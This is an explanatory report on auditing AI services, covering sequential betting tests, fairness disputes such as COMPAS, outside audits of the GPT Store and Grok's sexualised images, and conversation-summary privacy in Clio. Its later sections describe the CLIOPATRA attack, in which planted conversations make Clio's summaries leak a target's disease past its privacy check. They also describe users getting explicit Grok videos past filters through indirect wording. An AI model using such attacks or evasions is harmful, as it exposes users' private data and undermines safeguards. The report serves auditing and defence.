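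More regular statistics would help. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation. These figures exclude the company's own referrals of potentially violent users. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026.

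### What an auditor could check instead

An auditor can test the response process with *seeded test cases*, which are realistic conversations that the auditor adds to the service without telling the reviewers. Some should contain misuse, and others should be harmless but look alarming, such as a crime writer's research. The auditor then follows each case from the first flag to the final decision, and a few trusted managers make sure no test reaches the police.

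If staff handle 90 of 100 harmful test cases correctly, they probably handle between about 83% and 94% of all cases of that kind correctly. The result is weak evidence of how they would handle methods that the auditor didn't think of. The tests should therefore include cases from recent incidents, such as a banned user who returns on the same device or someone who describes an attack without naming a date.

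Samples of unflagged traffic can reveal misuse that nobody anticipated. If an auditor examines 30,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no misuse, the true rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A service with 10 million sessions a day could still have up to 1,000 harmful ones.

Auditors can find more missed misuse with the same effort by concentrating on sessions that scored just below the monitor's threshold. Suppose there are 100,000 of these and the auditor finds five cases of misuse in a random sample of 1,000. Each sampled session represents 100, so the monitor probably missed about 500 cases in that group. The auditor should still take a smaller sample from the low-scoring sessions and review several weeks of activity from some accounts to find misuse split into harmless-looking parts.

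*Time to action* should be measured from the first harmful act, if the records show it, until the harm stops. Measuring only from flag to ban leaves out slow detection and offenders who come back. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI flagged and banned the first account in the same month, which might have looked like a success in a table of response times. Auditors should also count unresolved cases, because a company that closes nine cases in one day each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days still has a median of one day.

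*Appeals upheld*, the bans a company reverses after a complaint, provide some evidence about wrongful bans. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts, receives 500 appeals and reverses 100 bans. That is 20% of appeals but only 1% of bans. Neither figure is the error rate, since many innocent people never appeal and a careless reviewer may reject good appeals. To estimate the error rate, new reviewers could examine a random sample of 400 bans without seeing the original decisions. If they found 20 mistakes, the error rate would be about 5%, or roughly 500 wrongful bans, of which the appeals corrected at most 100.

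An auditor should apply the same blind review to cases that staff closed without a referral, and should read every case in which a manager overruled a recommendation to call the police. This works only if the company's records of human decisions include the recommendations that managers rejected.

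## Statistical tests that can run without end

An auditor can detect discrimination by a lender's AI system only across many loan decisions, and new decisions arrive every day. To stop it early, the auditor has to test the data repeatedly, but an ordinary significance test's stated false-positive rate holds only if the auditor runs the test once.

### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

A significance test produces a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system treated both groups equally. Auditors commonly report a disparity when the p-value falls below 5%, so a fair system has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a single test. If the auditor tests a fresh batch of decisions each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This chance exceeds 50% after two weeks and 99% after 100 days.

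Rerunning the test on all the data collected so far slows the build-up of false alarms, because each day's result shares data with the last, but it does not prevent them. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who checks a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Even when a system is fair, its p-value keeps fluctuating, so an auditor who stops the first time it falls below 5% will report a disparity that does not exist.

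One remedy is to start with a threshold of 2.5% and halve it at every further test, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. By the tenth test, however, the p-value must fall below about 0.005%, so the auditor will miss all but the largest gaps. A *sequential test* avoids this trade-off by letting the auditor check the result after every new observation without raising the risk of a false alarm above its stated limit.

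### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a sequential test as a game in which an imaginary gambler bets that a system is unfair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. For each pair of cases, one from group A and one from group B, the auditor chooses a stake, λ, before seeing the outcomes and then multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ × (outcome in group A − outcome in group B)

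An approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, so a positive λ is a bet that the system favours group A. The auditor rejects the hypothesis of equal treatment when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the target is 20. With λ = 0.4, the first five pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiply by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Rejected | 1.4 | 1.40 |
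| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Rejected | Approved | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Approved | Rejected | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 5 | Approved | Rejected | 1.4 | 1.65 |

If the system treats the groups equally, the expected difference is zero and every bet is fair. Over many imagined repetitions of the audit, the average wealth therefore stays at 1, however the auditor picks λ from earlier results and whenever the auditor stops. Now suppose that a share *p* of these audits reached 20 and stopped there. They alone would contribute at least 20*p* to the average. Wealth cannot fall below zero, so the other audits cannot cancel this out, and *p* can be at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality. If *K*ₜ is the wealth after *t* pairs and the system is fair,

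P(*K*ₜ ≥ 1/α for some *t* ≥ 1) ≤ α

The words "for some *t*" include any point in the audit. The auditor can check the results after every pair, stop for any reason or continue for years, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

### How long detection takes

Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B. In 35% of pairs only the applicant from A gets a loan (0.7 × 0.5), in 15% only the applicant from B does (0.3 × 0.5), and in the rest the wealth stays the same. Because wealth grows by multiplication, its typical growth is the average logarithm:

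0.35 × ln 1.4 + 0.15 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.041 per pair

The target of 20 has a logarithm of about 3.0, so the wealth typically reaches it after about 73 pairs. By chance, roughly one audit in ten would need more than 150 pairs. If the lender approved 60% of both groups, the logarithm of the wealth would fall by an average of 0.042 per pair, and the wealth would usually shrink slowly toward zero.

Smaller gaps take much longer to find. With approval rates of 65% and 55%, the test needs about 290 pairs even with the best stake, so halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs. Requiring stronger evidence adds far fewer. Lowering α from 5% to 1% in the original example raises the target to 100 but the typical wait only to 112 pairs.

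The example is generous to the auditor, because 0.4 happens to be the best stake for those approval rates. A stake of 0.8 would shrink the wealth on average even though the disparity is real. Chugg and colleagues therefore start λ at zero and let an algorithm adjust it after each pair, within limits of −0.5 and 0.5. The algorithm also learns which group the system favours. They prove that the test will eventually detect any constant gap, Δ, and that the expected wait grows no faster than

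(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α))

An auditor whose budget runs out before the wealth reaches the target can draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and reject if the wealth is at least that number divided by α. At α = 0.05, a final wealth of 10 would give a 50% chance of rejection. The mathematics is sound, but a regulator might struggle to defend a penalty that depended on a random draw.

### Adjustments for real systems

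Exact equality is often too strict a standard. To allow a tolerance, the gambler splits the money between two bets, one that A is ahead by more than the tolerance and one that B is. The auditor rejects when either bet has grown 40-fold. The wait depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance. If the true gap is 20 points, allowing a tolerance of 5 points makes the wait roughly 1.8 times as long.

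Models and applicants also change, so a disparity may begin partway through the audit. The bound on detection time, measured from when the disparity begins, is still the same up to a constant factor. A disparity that soon disappears may go undetected. The auditor can also use data collected for another purpose by giving more weight to the kinds of people the sample under-represents, although this slows detection.

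Chugg and colleagues tried the method on data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. They compared it with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce. Without correction, the permutation tests were occasionally faster, but only with false positive rates of around half or more. With the halving rule, they were usually slower than betting. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, even the corrected permutation tests sometimes exceeded their limit on false positives, while betting stayed within it.

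### Watching many groups at once

A national lender may serve hundreds of combinations of region, product and customer group. An auditor can run a separate bet on each combination, but every extra bet adds another chance of a false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the target each bet must reach by the number of bets. With 250 bets and α = 0.01, the target rises from 100 to 25,000.

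This correction uses only the stream with the strongest evidence, which wastes evidence if many streams are slightly unfair. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares it with three ways of pooling the evidence. The table shows how the methods' upper bounds on the expected wait grow when the number of streams, *k*, is large and α is small.

| Wealth that the auditor tracks | One stream deviates | All streams deviate |
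|---|---|---|
| Largest single stream (Bonferroni) | ln(1/α) + ln *k* | ln(1/α) + ln *k* |
| Average of all streams | ln(1/α) + ln *k* | ln(1/α) |
| Product of all streams | ln(1/α) + *k* ln *k* | (1/*k*) ln(1/α) |
| Half the average plus half the product | ln(1/α) + ln *k* | (1/*k*) ln(1/α) |

The product grows very quickly when most streams are unfair, but when only one is, the shrinking wealth of the fair streams reduces it. The balanced test in the last row does nearly as well as the best choice in either situation, so the auditor does not need to guess how many streams are unfair.

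Simulations with 250 streams, each repeated 1,000 times, supported this. When only a few streams deviated, the product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps, while the balanced test raised one about as quickly as the average. When 30% deviated, all four methods took similar times, mostly between 140 and 200 steps. When 75% deviated, the product and the balanced test needed 50 steps or fewer, and the other two took longer.

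Bharti and colleagues also audited ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images, on ten combinations of scan type and body part. Its predictions were off by at least 5 percentage points on average in eight of the ten, and the product and the balanced test detected this first. After the researchers corrected the predictions for everything except colon endoscopy, Bonferroni and the average were fastest, and the balanced test was almost as fast.

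Multiplying evidence across streams is safe only if the streams are independent. If the same applicants appear under both "women" and "over 50", the product counts their results twice. A pooled alarm also shows only that something is wrong in at least one stream, so the auditor still has to find out which one.

### Choosing the next test from earlier results

Auditors who look for weaknesses rarely follow a fixed plan. They try a few cases, see which fail and try similar ones, often with only 10 to 50 cases in total. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when cases are chosen this way, but a betting test is, as long as the auditor places each bet before seeing the result.

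Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use the idea to test whether a system performs acceptably for every subgroup above a certain size, such as 5% of cases. The auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it and bets that the system falls below the required standard there. If the standard is 83% correct and the auditor bets on 58%, a correct answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.58/0.83, or 0.70, and an error multiplies it by 0.42/0.17, or 2.47. If the true figure is 58%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 17 cases.

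Those percentages come from an audit of an AI pipeline that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, and the pipeline agreed with them 88% of the time. That average would have met the 83% standard, but 11 categories fell short, the worst at 58%. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

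Another experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions to audit a simulated system that was weak in chemistry. Each audit ran 100 times, with at most 250 questions per run. Adaptive auditors found the weakness far more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. An auditor given the right place to look in advance could prove the weakness with 15 to 25 questions, so expert knowledge can save a lot of testing.

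The method can also pass a system if the auditor wins a separate bet that the search is not closing in on a weak subgroup. This bet can begin only after an agreed number of cases, which was 40 in the clinical audit. The paper proves that any earlier verdict would be no better than guessing, because the search might be about to succeed.

All these experiments measured accuracy. The same arithmetic would work for misuse if each case recorded whether a safeguard had blocked a fraudulent request. The number of cases needed would depend on how well the auditor can guess where the safeguard is weak.

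### Detecting a change nobody predicted

Sometimes the auditor wants to know whether a system has changed but does not know in advance how it might have changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the gambler form a new guess about the change at each step. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the texts, and the gambler bets on questions whose answers seem to have shifted.

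The guarantee is weaker than in a fairness audit, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Here, the guarantee only sets a minimum for the average time until one occurs. With α = 0.001, the monitor should process at least 1,000 items on average before a false alarm, after which the auditor resets it. The guarantee is also approximate, because the monitor compares new items with a sample from before the change. A sample of 30 was enough in the experiments.

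The researchers tested the method at the University of California, San Francisco, on notes that an AI scribe drafted and clinicians edited, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that adapted their guesses detected the change substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. The language model's questions also helped to explain the change by showing that clinicians less often restructured the drafts or deleted redundant material after the update. The update had improved the notes, so such an alarm is a reason to recheck earlier findings but is not in itself evidence of harm.

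### COMPAS and the choice of criterion

A betting test bets on a particular number, and the dispute over COMPAS shows how much the choice of number matters. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) found in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the program's predictions of reoffending were right about equally often for white (59%) and black (63%) defendants. But among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

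Northpointe, the developer, reanalysed the data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica replied that the results look very different to defendants whom the program wrongly classified as future criminals. Using a single auditing tool, Vadlamani and colleagues confirm ProPublica's claim when they check false positive rates and Northpointe's when they check the share of high-risk labels that are wrong.

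Invented figures show how both can be true. Here the program catches 60% of reoffenders in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| High-risk labels that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 40% | 17% |

When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot give every group both equally reliable labels and the same false positive and false negative rates. In this example, a betting test on false positive rates would raise an alarm, while a test on the reliability of the labels would probably never raise one. More data would only strengthen both results.

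### What an alarm or a silence leaves open

An alarm is evidence of a disparity, not of intent. Approval rates of 70% for one group and 50% for another could result from a deliberate instruction, biased training data or a difference in applicants' incomes. The auditor can limit the comparison to applicants with similar incomes, but must then decide whether income is a legitimate reason for the disparity or itself reflects past discrimination. Proof of intent has to come from other records, such as the system's instructions and staff decisions. As with a monitor's flags, the share of alarms that are correct depends partly on how common the problem is.

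Ville's inequality limits the chance of falsely accusing a fair company, but a company can still evade detection by supplying misleading data. A lender could leave some rejected applicants out of its records, or discourage some people from applying, and the test would never accumulate enough evidence to raise an alarm. Auditors therefore need to compare the company's data with an independent source, such as complaints from the public.

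Honest mistakes in the data can also distort an audit, and can affect some criteria much more than others. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted the share of high-risk labels that were correct but hardly affected the false positive rates.

An audit that finds no weakness is the easiest to misread. In the science-question experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weakness. The verdict was correct for that particular search, but Zhou, Vossler and colleagues warn that people may take it as proof that the system is robust.

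*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a betting test to detect services that secretly answer some requests with a different model from the one they promised. In 2,000 simulated runs of up to 200 queries, the test flagged honest services 0.45% of the time. But when the substitute was nearly indistinguishable from the promised model, it flagged the dishonest service only 0.95% of the time. The paper treats such a result as indeterminate.

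An auditor who reports no alarm should also state the smallest gap the audit would probably have detected. After 100 pairs of loan decisions, the audit would probably have detected a gap of 20 points but could easily have missed a gap of 10 points.

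## Auditing from outside the company

Journalists, researchers and campaign groups often audit AI systems without the company's help. They cannot see who asked a system for what, so they gather their own evidence by querying the system, opening accounts on it, collecting what it publishes, or asking its users for data and complaints. A company cannot alter this evidence the way it could alter its own logs, but it can make the evidence hard to collect.

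Outside audits have seldom led to consequences such as a product recall or a new company policy. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) found this in a review of 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and of audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. Auditors also lacked suitable tools. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a catalogue of 390 audit tools, only 45 of which helped auditors discover harms. Many more helped them evaluate a system, which is useful only to an auditor who already knows what to look for.

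### Test queries and test accounts

The simplest outside audit uses *repeated test queries*. The auditor writes a fixed set of requests, sends them at regular intervals and compares the answers, as Facchini did with the startup pitches. This can show that a model has changed or a safeguard has weakened. Like a test before release, it cannot show whether anyone is misusing the system. It also misses any harm the queries don't cover, and a company that recognises the queries can treat them differently from ordinary traffic.

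*Test accounts* can show whether a system treats some people worse than others. The auditor opens accounts that differ in one respect, such as age, location or past behaviour, and has them make the same requests at the same time. To check whether a gambling company's chatbot exploits vulnerable customers, half the accounts could behave like people who have lost heavily and half like occasional players. The auditor should also compare identical accounts, to learn how much the chatbot's replies vary by chance. The auditor could use the results from matched pairs of accounts directly in a betting test.

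A test account lacks the years of personal data that a company may hold on a real customer, so auditors who use one can miss the most finely targeted manipulation. Test accounts also work poorly where a service, such as a lender, requires identity documents. Many companies forbid fake accounts and close any they find.

### GPTracker and the GPT Store

*Automated collection* of public outputs can cover far more of a service than test queries. The largest example is a study of OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers publish customised versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs. The store's homepage displayed only about 200 of them. For *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) built software that searched the store every two weeks from March 2024 for each of the 10,000 most common English words and saved the public details of every GPT it found. If a GPT from an earlier round was missing from the results,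 the software visited its page to check whether it still existed. The researchers collected 755,297 GPTs in 16 rounds over eight months.

A language model then read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions, and scored it against 11 kinds of use that OpenAI prohibited. To choose a threshold, two researchers labelled 459 GPTs by hand. At the best threshold, only 74% of the flagged GPTs in this sample were misuse, so the researchers did not rely on the scores alone. They read all 3,166 GPTs that passed the threshold and kept the 2,051 that both considered misuse. These were made by 1,634 builders.

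| Violation | GPTs | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | Hacking and getting around restrictions |
| Fraud | 544 | Disguising AI-written text |
| Economic harm | 338 | Gambling and sports betting |
| Pornography | 174 | Sexual content |
| Physical harm | 156 | Weapons |
| Malware | 148 | Malicious code |
| Hate speech | 123 | Insults |
| Privacy violation | 50 | Collecting personal details |
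| Political lobbying | 26 | Campaign material |
| Government decisions | 8 | Migration and asylum |

Some GPTs appear in more than one row. The researchers found none in the eleventh category, child sexual abuse material.

These figures count breaches of OpenAI's rules, and some breaches do much more harm than others. The most popular misused GPT, with about 300,000 conversations, helped people get AI-written text past detectors, which may be dishonest but is much less harmful than stealing someone's savings.

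The total of 2,051 GPTs, about 0.3% of the collection, is also a minimum. The hand-labelled sample contained no GPT that scored below 0.5, so nobody knows how many the scoring missed. The English search words probably missed some GPTs in other languages, and builders could hide their purpose behind a harmless description.

To find some of these hidden cases, Shen and colleagues ran the web addresses that GPTs displayed through VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 90 security vendors. They found 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs. One builder made 21 GPTs on subjects such as quantum computing and cryptocurrency, and all of them sent users to a harmless-looking address that redirected to a suspected phishing site.

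The researchers also tested whether misused GPTs did what they advertised, using software to ask 1,314 of them their suggested opening questions. Among GPTs that used no extra tools, the answer rate was 84% for malware, 59% for fraud and 46% for hate speech. OpenAI limited how many questions each account could ask, so testing every GPT in the store would have taken four to six years. The audit would therefore have missed a GPT that concealed its purpose and displayed no web address.

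Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them were gone two weeks later. Many had been in the store for months despite OpenAI's own review process. The repeated searches also caught five builders who replaced a GPT after its removal, which a one-time audit could not have shown. One of them just dropped the word "JAILBROKEN" from the name for the new version.

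### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports an early count made for the European research group AI Forensics. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports another by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports counts by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

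| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, classified by a Google model, with 100 checked by hand | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh | Images posted during 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour |
| New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, classified by two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
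| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in 11 days |

The last two totals differ by more than a million, mainly because they measure different things. The New York Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. CCDH counted men, women and children, and its definition of a sexualised image included revealing clothing such as swimwear. Sampling error explains almost none of the gap, since a random sample of 20,000 gives CCDH's 65% a margin of error of about one percentage point.

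The estimate for children is much less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000 across the 4.6 million images reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, later described the figure as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material, which treats the estimate as a minimum and uses a narrower definition than CCDH's.

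CCDH's report did not give the number of images that lacked the subject's consent, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Bouchaud reports that about 95% of posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies, the person who called on Grok had not written the original post. These figures suggest that lack of consent was widespread, but they don't measure it, because they cover every kind of request and many of the photographs may have shown someone other than the person who posted them.

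Repeating the count showed whether X's response had worked. X limited image generation to paying users in early January and later announced a block on requests for revealing images of real people. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's separate website could still produce far more explicit material, which a count of public posts on X would miss. Months later, researchers told WIRED that new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Users were still getting graphic videos by describing them indirectly.

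Regulators moved quickly at first. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its records about Grok until the end of 2026. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general followed two days later. The two largest counts came out only on 22 January, so they cannot have prompted these steps, but they showed the scale of a problem that victims and journalists had already exposed. AI Forensics passed examples from Grok's website to French regulators.

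The later stages were slower. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, and in December Vergnolle described the Commission's investigation as a critical test of the EU's platform law.

### Donated data and complaints

Automated collection cannot reach private conversations, but users can share their own. In an audit based on *donated data*, volunteers export their chat histories or install a browser extension that records what a service shows them. This can reveal how a companion chatbot treats the same person over several months, which test accounts can only imitate. However, volunteers are rarely typical users, and someone who uses AI for fraud is unlikely to donate their data. Chat histories also contain details about people who never agreed to take part.

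*Complaint records* require less of users, and auditors can test them as they arrive. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) compare each group's share of complaints with its share of all the system's users. If women over 50 make up 10% of a lender's applicants but 20% of its complainants, their ratio is 2. A sequential test, such as the betting test, flags the group once there is enough evidence that its ratio exceeds a set limit.

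The ratio depends on how often a group suffers harm and on how readily its members complain:

share of complaints ÷ share of users = relative rate of harm × relative readiness to report

Invented figures show how this can mislead an auditor. In each column, 1 is the average for all users:

| Group | Rate of harm | Readiness to report | Ratio in the complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
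| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The test would flag groups A and B equally, although B suffers no more harm than average. It would miss C, whose members suffer as much harm as A's but may distrust the authorities or not know where to complain. Collecting more complaints would not correct either mistake.

Dai and colleagues deal with the first mistake by assuming a limit on how far reporting rates differ. If a group's ratio is at least 1.75 and its members report harm at most 1.25 times as readily as average, they must suffer harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. An auditor cannot check the assumed limit from the complaints alone and needs other evidence, such as a survey that asks people whether they were harmed and whether they complained.

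The researchers first tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With a limit of 2, their betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, but an auditor of a new AI system might not know what to look for.

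The second trial used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated the complaints. The aim was to find groups whose members often had healthy finances but were refused a loan. If applicants with the healthiest finances complained most, a limit of 1.2 led to an alarm after 638 complaints on average. Raising the limit to 1.8, to allow for a group that reports 1.5 times as readily as average, increased the wait to more than 16,000 complaints.

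The complaint test measures differences between groups, so it would not detect a system that harmed everyone equally. An outsider may also lack reliable figures on who uses the system, and without them the ratio has no baseline.

### Access to data and legal protection

The EU's Digital Services Act gave outside auditors new rights. Under Article 40(12), very large platforms must give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data.

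In practice, access still depends heavily on the platform. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes how the watchdog AlgorithmWatch requested data to find "nudify" apps. Apple and Google made access to their app stores fairly easy, while Meta imposed burdensome rules. X refused the request in June 2025, saying the project had not shown a link to the risks covered by the Act, and did not answer AlgorithmWatch's complaint. At the end of 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

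The Act also leaves out much of the AI industry because it regulates platforms. In January 2026, AI Forensics noted that the Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and apps, where the most explicit images were appearing.

A right to data does not protect an auditor who opens test accounts or collects posts without permission. Birhane and colleagues warned that outside auditors were vulnerable to retaliation from companies. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok count. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can use up a small organisation's time and money and discourage others from similar work.

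A *safe harbour* would reduce this risk. It is a commitment, in law or from the company, not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers with hacking. That policy covers research into security flaws, so it may not protect people who test for discrimination or manipulation, and it does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

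## Protecting the privacy of the people whose use is audited

Misuse is so rare that auditors looking for it will mostly read the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, even if they open only the ones a monitor has flagged. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A company or government that could search all these conversations would have a powerful means of surveillance, even if it built the system only to catch criminals.

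### How Clio summarises conversations

One way to reduce the intrusion is to let software read the conversations and show people only summaries of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early system of this kind at Anthropic, which later researchers have adapted and attacked. It works in five steps:

1. *Extract features.* A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
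2. *Group similar conversations.* Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. *Remove small groups.* Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. *Summarise each group.* A model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
5. *Check the summaries.* Another model deletes any group whose description still contains private information.

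Clio might summarize a message to a named bank about an overdraft as "write a letter about a debt" and put it in a group called "correspondence with banks". Analysts see the group's description and size, but not the message. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio put 94% in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

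Anthropic loosens these protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It skips steps 3 and 5, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's public assurance that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations therefore applies to research, not to misuse investigations.

In this mode, Clio exposed a network of accounts that were all requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also showed that other monitors had wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because Clio finds patterns across many conversations, it is poorly suited to finding one person planning a serious crime.

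### What CLIOPATRA extracted

Clio's privacy protections depend on language models following instructions, which an outsider may be able to disrupt. In *CLIOPATRA* (March 2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz reported an attack in which someone plants conversations among those Clio will analyse, so that its summaries reveal what another user wrote. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's own service. Their targets were 100 invented medical chats, mixed with 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection.

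The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. In the main version, the attacker gave an answer only when a summary seemed to reveal it. The results depended heavily on which models ran the copy of Clio:

| Models | Targets for which the attacker gave an answer | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 20% | 100% |
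| Gemma (Google) | 19% | 100% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 17% | 100% |

Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone gave the right disease for 22% of all targets. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, but Clio's instructions weren't designed for Qwen, so the Claude figure is a better guide to Anthropic's system.

Leaks also became rarer as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of exposed targets fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. A typical user of a large service would therefore face a small risk, but some targets would still have their illness revealed.

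Across the four sets of models, Clio's final check rejected none of the 163 summaries that gave away a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top mark for privacy. Age, gender and illness each looked too general to identify anyone, but the attacker could combine them with what they already knew. A disguised version of the attack produced summaries that looked harmless, so human reviewers might miss it too, and it worked almost as often with the Claude models.

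Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and used it to give three outside research groups aggregate data, drawn from about 250,000 conversations per group. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic considers it possible but impractical for an attacker to plant conversations. The attacker would not know a study's question or dates in advance, the planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling, and staff read every summary before release.

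Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design. They add that malicious users already send conversations to AI services in bulk. The Imperial team worked from finished summaries, so its result does not show whether planting conversations would work. Nobody has published a test of the attack on the live service. Kairouz, who works at Google, also helped create Urania, a rival to Clio with stronger formal guarantees.

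### What differential privacy guarantees

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, rebuilt a Clio-like system around *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the results. For any possible result,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, including someone's conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the exceptions δ allows. At ε = 25, the factor is about 72 billion, which guarantees very little privacy.

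Systems usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise to counts. With a common type of noise and the privacy parameter ε set to 1, a count is off by about one on average. A count of 5,000 fraudulent conversations would appear as roughly 5,000, but the noise would hide whether any single conversation was included. An auditor could learn that a type of fraud is growing but not which account is responsible.

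Even weak privacy settings made the CLIOPATRA attack less reliable. Against a version of Urania with ε = 25, 15–51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the models. At ε = 50, 58–100% were correct.

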